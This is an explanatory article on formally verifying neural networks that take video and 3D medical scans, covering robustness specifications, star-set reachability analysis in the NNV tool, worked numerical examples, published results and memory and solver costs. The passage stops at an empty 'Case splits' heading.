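# Formal verification of neural networks that take video and three-dimensional input

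## What does it mean to verify a neural network that takes video?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. For a neural network, the specification is usually a statement about a whole set of inputs. For example, it might be that a network which recognises actions in video labels a certain clip "running", and still does so after any alteration that changes no pixel value by more than a small amount. Testing cannot establish this, because each test covers only one input and there are too many to try. Even for a very small clip of four grey frames, each 32 by 32 pixels, there are 4,096 pixel values. If each can rise by one level of brightness, fall by one level or stay the same, the number of possible clips has 1,955 digits.

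Interest in such proofs grew after the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) surveys 39 verification methods and covers only multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of network, because most of the research did the same. Methods for video came later. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version of NNV, an open-source verification tool from Vanderbilt University. NNV is the only tool in the paper's comparison that takes three-dimensional data. *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks* (Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio, 2026), from Imperial College London, presents a separate method for video and three-dimensional medical images.

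### Clips and scans as arrays

A network receives a video clip as a block of numbers with four axes: height, width, channels and frames. The channels hold colour, usually one value each for red, green and blue. Sixteen colour frames of 112 by 112 pixels come to 602,112 numbers. An MRI or CT scan has the same structure, but it is a stack of flat slices, so depth replaces time. Each point in the stack, called a voxel, usually has one grey value instead of three colour values. Tumlin and colleagues use one definition for both kinds of data.

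Many networks for video and for volumes use 3D convolutions, in which a small filter slides over height, width and a third axis, multiplying and adding as it goes. The arithmetic is the same whether the third axis is time or depth, and so is any proof about it. One piece of software can therefore verify both kinds of network. NNV does so, using one variety of star set to describe sets of inputs for both.

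The block of numbers that represents a video has no units, so converting between frames and seconds requires the frame rate. *Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification* (Sharan, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical driving scenario in which a truck appears in frame 10 and veers into the lane within 2 seconds. Those 2 seconds are 20 frames at ten frames per second and 60 frames at thirty. Frames also have a direction in time. Reversing a clip of a door opening produces a clip of a door closing, whereas reversing a stack of scan slices produces a mirror image of the same anatomy.

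Slices have a physical spacing instead of a frame rate. *What is VolumeViz*, from the manual for the visualisation package Open Inventor, gives the spacing along an axis as the volume's extent divided by the number of voxels along that axis, though the spacing need not be uniform. If voxels lie 1 mm apart within a slice and the slices lie 5 mm apart, a filter of 3 by 3 by 3 voxels covers roughly 3 by 3 by 15 mm of tissue.

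This matters for verification because a proof applies only to the array. A guarantee for a clip at thirty frames per second does not cover the same event at ten, and a guarantee for a scan with thin slices does not cover one with thick slices. The order of the axes can also confuse users. *Set Representations*, a guide to NNV from VeriVITAL, the laboratory that develops it, gives the order as height, width, depth, channels in one place and as height, width, channels, frames in another. A user who follows the wrong one can put slices where the colour channels belong.

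### The property to prove

A classifier is a function *f* that takes an array *x* and returns one score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The perturbation set is the set of altered inputs that a guarantee is meant to cover. In most of the literature this is an L-infinity ball, which contains every array whose values each differ from the original by at most ε (epsilon):

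B(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every position i }

Brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, and programs rescale it to the range 0 to 1, so ε = 1/255 lets each value change by up to one level. The values change independently, so the ball around a clip includes versions in which a pixel gets brighter in frame 3, darker in frame 4 and brighter again in frame 5. Varghese and colleagues object that real disturbances, such as a sticker on a road sign, persist from frame to frame. Other perturbation sets exist for that reason, but the ball is the usual starting point.

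Local robustness is the property that the answer stays the same throughout the ball around one input. If *y* is the class of the original clip, the network is robust there when, for every x′ in the ball and every other class *j*,

f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) > 0

Apart from the treatment of ties, this is how Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) state the problem in *No Soundness in the Real World*. Subtracting one score from the other can show which is larger even when their separate ranges overlap. Suppose that one score always equals t + 1 and the other equals t, where t can be anything from 0 to 5. The scores range from 1 to 6 and from 0 to 5, but their difference is always 1.

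A network can be robust without being correct. For example, a classifier that labels every clip "running" is perfectly robust. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust. Johnson (2024) notes in *Neural Network Verification for Robustness of Malware Classifiers* that certified accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy. How useful a proof is also depends on the choice of ε. Meng and colleagues warn that a proof for a negligible ε gives little information about real robustness, and that with a large ε the altered input may look so different that a new answer is reasonable.

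Many verifiers calculate the reachable set, which contains all outputs that the network can produce from the perturbation set. The network is robust if no output in the reachable set puts another class ahead. Johnson gives the example of a toy network with three inputs, two outputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons each. Its exact reachable set is a union of 1,250 polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes. He plots the outputs for 8,000 random inputs beside it. These samples could miss an unsafe output, but the polytopes include every possible output.

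### One neuron, with numbers

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. Most work on verification concerns the ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged.

For example, a neuron can respond to a pixel getting brighter by giving the pixel's value in frame 1 a weight of −1 and its value in frame 2 a weight of +1, with zero bias. In the original clip the two values are 0.5 and 0.6, so the sum is 0.1. If ε is 0.1, the value in frame 1 can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the value in frame 2 anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. The smallest possible sum is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 and the largest is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The ReLU turns the interval [−0.1, 0.3] into [0, 0.3]. Varghese and colleagues give a formula for whole layers that produces the same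 bounds on the sum. The bounds are the original sum plus or minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which here is 0.1 ± 0.1 × 2.

This brightening neuron is unstable because its sum can be negative or positive within the perturbation set. The ReLU changes the sum to zero for some clips in the set and leaves it unchanged for others. The neuron is unstable only when ε is above 0.05. With ε = 0.04, for example, the interval would be [0.02, 0.18] and the ReLU would never change the sum. The neuron would then only multiply and add, which a verifier can easily handle exactly.

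A second neuron, the darkening neuron, has the two weights exchanged, so its sum lies in [−0.3, 0.1] and its output in [0, 0.1]. A neuron in the next layer adds the two outputs to measure change in either direction. Interval arithmetic adds their intervals and gives [0, 0.4]. But a pixel cannot get brighter and darker at once, so at most one of the two neurons is active and the total never exceeds 0.3. The computed interval is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every possible output and some impossible ones. Interval bound propagation (IBP) repeats this arithmetic through all the layers of a network. It is very fast, but the excess tends to grow from layer to layer.

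An exact method can find the true limit by splitting the problem into cases. In one case the pixel gets brighter or stays the same, and in the other it gets darker. Each case determines what both ReLUs do, so simple algebra gives the exact range. However, the number of cases can double with every unstable neuron, so 40 unstable neurons could require about a trillion cases. Meng and colleagues work through a network with four ReLUs that needs 16 cases.

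### Three verdicts

Suppose the specification requires the total change in this small example to stay below 0.45. The interval bound of 0.4 proves it. If the limit is 0.25 instead, a pixel value of 0.4 in frame 1 and 0.7 in frame 2 is a counterexample, because the change is 0.3. With a limit of 0.35, the specification is true, but the interval bound is too high to prove it, so a verifier that has only intervals must return "unknown". A verifier that splits cases can return "proved".

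Tools for neural networks return these same three verdicts: proved, counterexample found, or unknown. "Unknown" means the method could not settle the question, so a counterexample may or may not exist. Tumlin and colleagues ran NNV on ten four-frame clips of handwritten digits, with ε at 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255. At every ε, the tool proved robustness for seven clips and returned "unknown" for three. They attribute the unknown results to over-approximation. The average run took under 38 seconds and the limit was 30 minutes, so time was not the obstacle.

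A method is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. Interval arithmetic is sound because its intervals contain every possible output. A method is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds, as splitting into cases does for ReLU networks. The term "complete" can mislead because its usage varies. Szász and colleagues require only that a complete method return "true" whenever the property is true. They point out that a search for counterexamples meets this definition if it returns "true" whenever it finds none. Such a search never rejects a robust network, but its approval doesn't prove that a network is robust.

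Ideally, a verifier would be sound, complete and fast. But verification is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently, so designers usually give up one of the three. According to Meng and colleagues, early methods gave up speed, while newer ones commonly give up completeness to stay sound on larger networks.

The field's annual competition penalises unsoundness heavily. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, nothing for "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer. When two tools disagreed, the organisers ran the network on the input that one of them offered as a counterexample, and a single run was enough to check it. The rules provide no equally simple check for a proof, so a false one is discovered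 only if another tool finds a counterexample.

Computer arithmetic also limits soundness. Proofs generally treat a network as a function on real numbers, but a deployed network uses floating-point numbers, whose precision is finite, so the order of operations can change a result. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 comes to 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour in a particular hardware or software environment, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. Such a network has to be sabotaged deliberately, but "proved robust" normally refers to the mathematical model of any network, which differs slightly from the program that runs in a hospital or a car.

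### Proof and attack

An attack searches for a counterexample by trying altered clips, keeping the alterations that lower the score of the correct class, and stopping when the network's answer changes. An altered clip that changes the answer disproves robustness for every perturbation set that contains it. If the attack fails, a counterexample may still exist that a better search would find.

Research on video classifiers shows how wide that gap can be. In *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) built an attack from two programs that learn by trial and reward, one choosing which frames to alter and the other choosing a small patch within each frame. The attack adds noise, blur or dead pixels to the patch, and repeats this until the classifier makes a mistake. It needs the classifier's scores but not its weights. One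 of the four targets was C3D, a 3D convolutional network, tested on clips from HMDB-51, a collection of human actions. An attack from 2020 succeeded on 42% of these clips, one from 2023 on 92%, and the new attack with Gaussian noise on 100%. An evaluator who had only the 2020 attack would have found no errors on 58% of the clips, and might have called the network fairly robust.

These attacks make different kinds of change, so their percentages do not all refer to one perturbation set. Wei, Wang and Yan (2023) made a narrower comparison in *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos*. They ran two versions of their attack on C3D, which differed in how they selected frames and regions. Random selection fooled the network on 86.7% of the clips, and trained selection on 100%. The random version therefore failed on the remaining clips because its search missed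 changes that would have fooled the network.

A successful attack is also limited evidence, because it does not show whether the network fails under smaller changes. Ramesh Babu and colleagues used Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.005, which typically moves a value by about 0.07, or 18 levels, if brightness runs from 0 to 1. A dead pixel can move much further. Their results therefore do not show whether C3D is robust in a ball with ε = 1/255, where each value may move by at most one level.

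In practice, an attack comes before a proof because it takes less computation. VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging*, a tutorial for NNV, first runs the network on two members of the ball around an image: the image with every pixel lowered by ε and the image with every pixel raised by ε. If either one changes the answer, the program reports "not robust" and stops. If neither does, it calculates the reachable set. This second step is necessary because the ball around even the tiny clip of 4,096 values has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ corners, and a counterexample may lie at any of them or somewhere in between.

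### Checking what a video shows

"Formal verification" also has another meaning in video research. NeuS-V, which Sharan and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025, checks the content of a video rather than the robustness of a network. It grades clips from text-to-video generators on whether they match the prompt, including the order of events. A language model translates the prompt into a formula of temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then assigns a probability to each elementary statement, such as "the cyclist turns", in each short run of frames. The program uses these probabilities to build an automaton, a chain of states with a probability for each step. A model checker, a standard tool of formal verification, computes how likely the chain is to satisfy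 the formula. After calibration, that probability becomes the clip's score.

Sharan and colleagues found that the scores correlate with human ratings more than five times as strongly as those of existing metrics. The model checker's calculation is formal verification in the classical sense, but it covers only one fixed clip, and its premises come from a neural network that nobody has verified. If the vision-language model labels a stationary cyclist as turning, the calculation is correct but starts from a false premise. The method also does not check whether changing a few pixels by one brightness level would change the vision-language model's answer.

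## How is reachability analysis carried out on a video?

Reachability analysis passes the whole set of altered clips through the network one layer at a time. The verifier computes the set of all outputs the first layer can produce from these clips, passes that set to the second layer, and continues until it has a set of class scores.

The verifier represents the possible neuron values after each layer as a set. Intervals give each neuron a separate range and ignore how neurons depend on each other, which is why the brightening and darkening neurons seemed able to be active at once. NNV instead uses star sets, which record these dependencies.

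### From vectors to videos

A star set consists of an anchor, a list of generators and some linear constraints. It contains every point that equals the anchor plus a multiple of each generator, where the multiples' coefficients satisfy the constraints.

Bak and Duggirala used star sets in 2017 to analyse linear dynamical systems. In 2019, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues applied them to neural networks that take vectors as input, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*. Their main test case was ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons.

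*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) extended this approach to images by introducing the ImageStar, a star set whose anchor and generators are images. The mathematics stays the same, but keeping the image shape saves a lot of computation. Any convolution can be written as a matrix multiplication, but for a single filter applied to a clip of 4,096 values, the matrix has nearly 17 million entries, almost all of them zero. A 3 by 3 by 3 filter has only 27 weights. NNV's documentation page *ImageStar & VolumeStar* gives this as the reason for not flattening images into vectors.

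Video followed in 2025, when Sasaki, Manzanas Lopez, Robinette and Johnson presented *Robustness Verification of Video Classification Neural Networks* at the FormaliSE conference in Ottawa. They called their star set a VideoStar. NNV now calls it a VolumeStar, because it serves equally well for medical scans. Tumlin and colleagues define it as the set

Θ = { x : x = c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m, with Pα ≤ q }

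The anchor c and the generators v₁ to v_m are arrays of the same size as the input, with axes for height, width, channels and frames (or slices, for a scan). The coefficients α₁ to α_m are scalars. Each row of the matrix P, with the matching entry of q, gives one linear constraint on them. An ImageStar is defined in the same way but without the frame or slice axis, and the 2019 star set has only one axis.

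An L-infinity ball in this form has the original clip as its anchor and one generator for every pixel value. Each generator is a clip with a 1 at one position and zeros everywhere else. The constraints keep every coefficient between −ε and ε. For four grey frames of 32 by 32 pixels, this gives 4,096 generators and 8,192 constraints. A narrower set needs fewer generators. For example, a single generator with a 1 at every position in frame 3 describes that frame becoming brighter or darker as a whole.

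### Layers that only multiply and add

Because a 3D convolution only multiplies and adds, the verifier can process the anchor and the generators separately:

conv(c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m) = conv(c) + α₁conv₀(v₁) + … + α_m conv₀(v_m)

Here conv₀ is the same convolution without its bias. The bias must be added only once, so it is applied with the anchor. The result is another VolumeStar, with a new anchor and new generators but the same coefficients and constraints. It is exact, meaning it contains every possible output of the layer and no others.

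The coefficients keep their original meaning in every layer. If α₇ is 0.002, the seventh pixel value in the clip is 0.002 higher than in the original, and the seventh generator gives the change in the current layer's features per unit of α₇. If this pixel is in frame 5, its generator can be non-zero in frames 4, 5 and 6 after a 3 by 3 by 3 filter that moves one step at a time, and in frames 3 to 7 after a second such filter. The star set therefore records how a change in one frame spreads to features calculated from neighbouring frames.

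Average pooling shrinks an array by replacing each block of values with its mean. It is linear too, so the verifier applies it to the anchor and each generator. If a generator contains a single 1, pooling over 2 by 2 by 2 blocks turns it into 1/8. Batch normalisation rescales the values in each channel and adds an offset. The scale depends on the data during training but is fixed afterwards, so the verifier scales the anchor and generators and adds the fixed offset only to the anchor. Fully connected layers, which usually come last, work the same way once the verifier has flattened the arrays into vectors.

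These layers are also quick to process. In the ImageStar paper, Tran and colleagues timed a run on VGG19, a large image classifier, and found that ReLU and max pooling layers took most of the time.

### How a ReLU layer changes the set

A ReLU is not linear, so the verifier cannot apply it to the anchor and the generators separately. It has to consider the values each neuron's input can take across the whole set. The neuron's position in the frame does not affect this step. According to NNV's developer guide *Adding New Set Types*, the tool flattens a VolumeStar into an ordinary star set before a ReLU layer and restores its shape afterwards.

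For each neuron, the verifier first finds a lower limit l and an upper limit u on its input z. If l is zero or more, the ReLU leaves z unchanged. If u is zero or less, the output is always zero, so the verifier sets that neuron's entries in the anchor and every generator to zero. Both steps are exact. Only unstable neurons, where l is below zero and u is above zero, need further treatment.

The exact method splits the star set in two. One part gets the constraint z ≥ 0 and keeps its values, while the other gets z ≤ 0 and has the neuron's output set to zero. Each part continues through the network separately and may split again. In the worst case the number of star sets doubles with every neuron, but many combinations of these constraints are impossible. For one ACAS Xu network with 300 hidden neurons, the 2019 paper reports a reachable set of 421 stars instead of 2³⁰⁰.

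Splitting also shows which inputs violate a property, not only whether the property holds. For a property that this network violated, 60 of the 421 stars reached the unsafe region. Because the coefficients still refer to the original inputs, the constraints on those 60 stars describe every input that causes a violation. The program assembled them in about a second.

However, the exact method scaled poorly to images. Tran and colleagues also tried it on a network for handwritten digits, allowing all 784 pixels to change. The network had only 140 neurons, but the computer ran out of memory once ε rose above 0.0058, or about one and a half levels of brightness. On four larger networks, it did not finish within the one-hour limit.

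The approximate method avoids splitting. For each unstable neuron, it introduces a new coefficient β to stand for the neuron's output, with three constraints:

- β ≥ 0
- β ≥ z
- β ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

On a graph of output against input, these constraints enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true ReLU runs along the two lower sides, and the rest of the triangle contains outputs that cannot occur. The method is sound because the triangle always contains the true output. One star set remains one star set, but it gains a coefficient and three constraints for every unstable neuron.

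Other methods draw different shapes around the ReLU. Zonotopes, which are star sets whose coefficients each have a fixed range and no other constraints, need a parallelogram. DeepPoly uses a triangle with only one of the two lower sides, to keep its calculations simple. The 2019 experiments compared these shapes on 17 combinations of network and property that the exact method proved safe. The star triangle was enough to prove 14 of them, DeepPoly's triangle 6 and the parallelogram 5. The comparison used NNV's own versions of the two rival methods, which may differ from the originals.

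### A clip of two pixels

A very small example shows how the method works. A clip has two frames of one pixel each. The first pixel, x₁, can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the second, x₂, anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. The network applies two filters across both frames:

a = x₁ − x₂

b = x₂ − x₁ + 0.2

It then applies a ReLU to each and adds the results. Because a is always positive, its ReLU changes nothing, and the output is a + ReLU(b).

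Interval arithmetic gives a range of [0.1, 0.5] for a and [−0.3, 0.1] for b. The ReLU turns the range of b into [0, 0.1], so the output must lie in [0.1, 0.6]. But the output cannot reach the lower end of this range. An output of 0.1 would require a = 0.1 and ReLU(b) = 0. Since b = 0.2 − a, b is 0.1 when a is 0.1, and ReLU(b) is then 0.1 too.

A star set keeps this link. Its anchor is the clip (0.5, 0.2), its generators are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both coefficients lie between −0.1 and 0.1. After the filters,

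a = 0.3 + α₁ − α₂

b = −0.1 − α₁ + α₂

The neuron b is unstable, with l = −0.3 and u = 0.1, so the approximate method introduces β for its output. The three constraints become:

- β ≥ 0
- β ≥ −0.1 − α₁ + α₂
- β ≤ 0.05 − 0.25α₁ + 0.25α₂

The output is 0.3 + α₁ − α₂ + β. By the second constraint, this is at least 0.3 + α₁ − α₂ − 0.1 − α₁ + α₂, which simplifies to 0.2. By the third constraint, the output is at most 0.35 + 0.75(α₁ − α₂). Since α₁ − α₂ is at most 0.2, the upper limit is 0.5.

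The proved range is therefore [0.2, 0.5], which is exact because the output always equals the larger of a and 0.2. If the specification requires the output to stay above 0.15, intervals give "unknown" and the star set gives "proved". The star set needs the second constraint for this proof, because without it the lower limit would be 0.1. The parallelogram would give a lower limit of 0.125, which is also too low.

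In a real network, nobody can cancel the coefficients by hand, so the verifier solves a linear program, which means finding the smallest or largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. NNV also has a quicker estimate that uses only the separate range of each coefficient. Varghese and colleagues list two extra entries, l and u, in their description of the VideoStar, and NNV's code stores such a lower and upper limit for every coefficient. In the small example, this estimate gives [0.1, 0.6] for the output, the same range that intervals give, because it ignores the constraints that link a and b. The verifier has to solve a linear program to use those constraints.

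NNV therefore combines the two, using the estimate to identify neurons that are clearly stable and solving linear programs for the rest. The tool's "relaxed" methods save more time by also using the estimate for some of the remaining neurons, but they can prove far fewer cases. In one test by Tumlin and colleagues on ACAS Xu, the ordinary approximate method proved 10 of 20 cases and took 0.69 seconds on average, while a relaxed version proved only one and took 0.30 seconds.

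### Where the triangle is too large

The triangle gave an exact answer above because only one neuron was unstable, but it can also be exact with two. Intervals could not prove a limit of 0.35 for the brightening and darkening neurons, whereas a linear program with a triangle for each neuron finds the true maximum of 0.3 without splitting.

A small change to that network makes the triangles too loose to give the exact maximum. Let t be the change in brightness from frame 1 to frame 2, which lies between −0.1 and 0.3. One neuron calculates ReLU(t), another calculates ReLU(t − 0.1), and the output is the first minus twice the second. The true maximum output is 0.1, at t = 0.1. At that point, the first neuron's value is 0.1, but its triangle allows values up to 0.15, while the second neuron's triangle allows 0. The linear program therefore gives a maximum of 0.15, compared with 0.3 from intervals.

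A specification with a limit of 0.12 is true, but the approximate method returns "unknown". Splitting on the first neuron would prove it. These errors can build up in a deep network because each layer receives a set that is already too large. The limits l and u then move further apart, more neurons appear unstable, and their triangles grow.

### Max pooling

Max pooling keeps the largest value in each block. If one position always holds the largest value, the verifier copies that value. Otherwise, which position holds it depends on the coefficients, and the verifier must again split or relax.

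The ImageStar paper works through a block in which either of two positions can hold the maximum. One has the value 4 + α, where α lies between −2 and 2, and the other is always 3. The exact method makes two star sets, one for α ≥ −1, where the maximum is 4 + α, and one for α ≤ −1, where the maximum is 3. The approximate method introduces a coefficient β with the constraints β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3 and β ≤ 6.

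The last constraint is crude because its upper limit on β is the same for every α. When α is −2, the true maximum is 3, but the constraint still allows β to be as high as 6. For a ReLU, the upper side of the triangle slopes with the input.

Max pooling is harder to analyze on video because its blocks can extend over time. A block of 2 by 2 pixels has four candidates for the maximum, and the same block across two frames has eight. In the worst case, the exact method creates a separate star set for every combination of candidates across all the blocks. Network designers can avoid this problem by using average pooling instead.

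### Comparing the classes

After the last layer, the verifier has a star set of class scores, each a linear expression in the coefficients. The lead of the correct class y over another class j is

(c_y − c_j) + α₁(v₁,y − v₁,j) + … + α_m(v_m,y − v_m,j)

For each other class, a linear program finds the smallest value of this lead under the constraints, so ten digits take nine linear programs. If the smallest lead is positive for every other class, the network is robust. According to NNV's *Custom Verification Workflows*, the user can also describe an unsafe region of outputs, such as all those where class j scores at least as high as class y, and the tool checks whether the reachable set intersects it.

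If the smallest lead is negative and the sets are exact, some clip produces that lead, and putting the same coefficients into the original star set gives the clip. With triangles, the negative lead may come from a combination that cannot occur, so the verdict is "unknown".

Tran and colleagues found both outcomes on VGG19. They took a picture of a bell pepper and an attack that made the network misclassify it, then tested whether the network was robust to the attack at 98% of its strength. The exact method showed that it was not, and one of the counterexamples was an image that VGG19 labelled "strawberry". The approximate method took about the same time, just over a minute, and returned "unknown".

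### Large networks and small sets

VGG16 and VGG19 are much larger than the networks in most verification papers, but these results don't establish that video networks are within reach, because the perturbation sets were extremely small. Each set had a single generator, the difference between the original image and the attacked one, and its coefficient could vary by only one or two ten-millionths, so each proof covered a very short line of images. An L-infinity ball around a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, the usual input size for these networks, would have 150,528 generators.

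The digit experiments in the same paper were also limited, because the attack darkened only the brightest pixels, about 25 per image in the widest setting. With these input sets, the approximate method proved 88 of 100 cases on the medium-sized network, while DeepPoly proved 38.

Tran and colleagues concluded that every method, including their own, can handle large networks only when the input set is small. This matters a great deal for video, because an L-infinity ball around a clip lets every pixel vary in every frame.

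### Results on traffic signs and digits

Two sets of published results show how NNV's star sets perform on such balls. The first is the 2025 results on traffic signs by Sasaki and colleagues, which Varghese and colleagues quote. The second comes from the September 2026 test of NNV3 on the digit clips mentioned earlier.

| Clips | ε | Proved robust | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, 16 frames | 1/255 | 196 of 215 (91.16%) | 222 s |
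| Traffic signs, 16 frames | 2/255 | 161 of 215 (74.88%) | 460 s |
| Traffic signs, 16 frames | 3/255 | 123 of 215 (57.21%) | 1,044 s |
| Digits, 4 frames | 1/255 | 7 of 10 | 35.5 s |
| Digits, 4 frames | 2/255 | 7 of 10 | 37.9 s |
| Digits, 4 frames | 3/255 | 7 of 10 | 36.5 s |

On the traffic signs, tripling ε cut the number of proofs by more than a third and made the average run almost five times as long. This is expected from the method, because a larger ε makes more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron adds a triangle and more linear programs. At ε = 3/255, an average clip took over 17 minutes.

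Varghese and colleagues report only the share of clips proved robust, so it is unclear how many of the remaining 92 at that ε were vulnerable. Each could have ended in a counterexample, an unknown result or a timeout. The figures come from a relaxed version of the method. The ordinary approximate version might have proved more clips robust, though it would probably have taken longer.

The percentages are probably not certified accuracy either. Varghese and colleagues call the measure the "proportion of robust samples verified", and they report that the original network was 87.5% accurate on still images. A network's certified accuracy can't exceed its accuracy on the same inputs, yet the highest percentage is 91.16%. The most likely explanation is that the 215 clips were all ones the network already classified correctly. If so, and if its accuracy on clips was also about 87.5%, its certified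 accuracy would be roughly 80% at 1/255 and 50% at 3/255.

The traffic-sign clips contain little that is specific to video. They are made from photographs in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. Varghese and colleagues repeated each photograph 16 times, with small shifts to imitate a moving camera, and say that this followed the original protocol. The network has to process all 16 frames, and the verifier has to cover independent changes in each, but one frame is enough to recognise the sign. The results therefore show that the arithmetic works on 16 frames, but they are weaker evidence about networks that depend on motion.

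Tumlin and colleagues ran the digit test on the ZoomIn-4f benchmark, using a 24-core desktop processor and 64 GB of memory. The results hardly changed with ε, unlike those for traffic signs. Perhaps the three unproved clips were difficult even at 1/255 and the other seven had plenty of margin, but ten clips are too few to tell.

The paper also tests still images. On 25 single digits, NNV proved every case, even at 8/255, in an average of 35 seconds or less. With a four-frame digit network, it could not prove every case even at 1/255. The difference can't all be attributed to the extra frames, because the two tests used different networks.

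A proof for one clip holds however many other clips the researchers tested. If a clip has a proof at 3/255, no change within the ball can alter the answer of the network as a mathematical function. But ten clips are too few to establish how often the method would succeed. If the ten were a random sample, a result of 7 out of 10 would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, at the 95% confidence level. For 196 out of 215, the range is about 87% to 95%.

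Even this narrower range applies only to similar clips and the same network. A larger sample of traffic signs would provide little evidence about a deeper network, longer clips or natural video. Tumlin and colleagues fairly describe their tests as "feasibility demonstrations". The tests show that NNV can propagate an L-infinity ball through a small network with 3D convolutions and obtain a proof in under a minute.

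### Networks the tool accepts

The claims about which networks NNV supports go much further than these results. Tumlin and colleagues name C3D, the target of the attacks described earlier, and I3D, another action-recognition network. NNV's version summary also lists both, but neither source gives a verification result for either network. The abstract of the NNV3 paper mentions action recognition among the new benchmarks, but the paper's only video test is the one on digits.

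Support in this sense means that the tool has rules for the types of layer in a network. NNV may not fully support C3D and I3D even in this sense. Its *Supported Architectures & Layers* lists 3D convolution and 3D average pooling, but max pooling only in two dimensions, and the published versions of C3D and I3D both use 3D max pooling. A user would apparently have to write the missing rule, or replace max pooling with average pooling and retrain the network, in which case a proof would not apply to the original network.

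Even with a rule for every layer, the calculation may not finish, or the final set may be too loose to prove anything. C3D's usual input is a clip of 602,112 numbers, so an L-infinity ball around it needs that many generators before the first layer, 147 times as many as the four small grey frames need.

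## Why does a video cost more to verify than an image?

A video has more pixel values than a single frame, so the star sets need more memory, the verifier has to solve more linear programs, more neurons may need splitting, and the bounds become looser. Memory grows with the square of the number of frames, while the number of cases created by splitting neurons can grow exponentially.

### Memory

An L-infinity ball around a clip with n values needs n generators of n numbers each. Four grey frames of 28 by 28 pixels have 4 × 28 × 28 = 3,136 values, so their generators contain 3,136² numbers, or about 9.8 million. At 4 bytes per number, that is 39 MB. The same calculation for other inputs gives:

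| Input | Values (n) | Memory for generators (4n² bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 grey frame, 28 × 28 | 784 | 2.5 MB |
| 4 grey frames, 28 × 28 | 3,136 | 39 MB |
| Scan, 32 × 32 × 32 | 32,768 | 4.3 GB |
| 30 colour frames, 32 × 32 | 92,160 | 34 GB |
| 1 colour image, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 91 GB |
| Scan, 64 × 64 × 64 | 262,144 | 275 GB |
| 16 colour frames, 112 × 112 | 602,112 | 1.45 TB |

A large photograph needs more memory than 30 small colour frames because memory here depends only on the number of values, whether or not one of the axes is time. These figures cover only the input. A convolution with 8 filters that keeps the resolution turns each array in the 30-frame set into one with 245,760 values, which raises the total from 34 GB to 91 GB.

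The table assumes dense storage, in which the program stores every zero. At the start, each generator has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, so a sparse format, which stores only the non-zero numbers and their positions, needs a few megabytes even for the largest clip. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, recommend sparse storage for still-image convolution matrices, which are also mostly zeros.

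Sparse storage helps most in the first few layers. A single pixel can affect 27 positions after one layer of 3 by 3 by 3 filters, 125 after two and 343 after three. With flat 3 by 3 filters, the numbers are only 9, 25 and 49, so the arrays fill up much faster for video. If the third layer has 16 filters at full resolution, the generators for the largest clip in the table contain about 3.3 billion non-zero numbers. Storing them with their positions takes 26 GB, compared with 7.7 TB in dense form. Sparse storage doesn't help in a fully connected layer, because every pixel can affect every neuron, but such layers usually have far fewer neurons.

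ReLU layers need memory too, because the approximate method adds a coefficient and three constraints for each unstable neuron. With 10,000 unstable neurons, verifying the 30-frame clip would add 30,000 constraints on 102,160 coefficients, which would take 12 GB to store in dense form. Tumlin and colleagues say that the number of frames and the frame size limit what NNV can verify with VolumeStars.

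### Solver calls

According to Varghese and colleagues, finding a neuron's lower and upper limits takes two linear programs. NNV often needs fewer, because its quick estimate already identifies the clearly stable neurons. If the perturbation set is a ball, the first ReLU layer needs no linear programs, because the coefficients still vary independently and the estimate is exact. From the second ReLU layer onwards, the triangles link the coefficients, so NNV needs linear programs for the neurons that the estimate leaves unresolved.

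A later layer with 8 filters at full resolution has 8,192 neurons for one colour frame of 32 by 32 pixels, which means up to 16,384 linear programs with at least 3,072 variables each. For 30 frames, it has 245,760 neurons, which means up to 491,520 programs with at least 92,160 variables each. The video therefore needs thirty times as many programs, each thirty times as large. Even if the time to solve a program grew only in proportion to its size, the layer would take 900 times as long, and solving time usually grows faster.

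The programs for one layer don't depend on each other, so several processor cores can share them. NNV's guide *Verification Methods* describes a setting for the number of cores. But 24 cores can make the work at most 24 times faster, which does not even offset the thirtyfold increase in the number of programs. The guide also describes a "relaxation factor" between 0 and 1, which sets how many of the programs the relaxed methods skip.

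### Case splits

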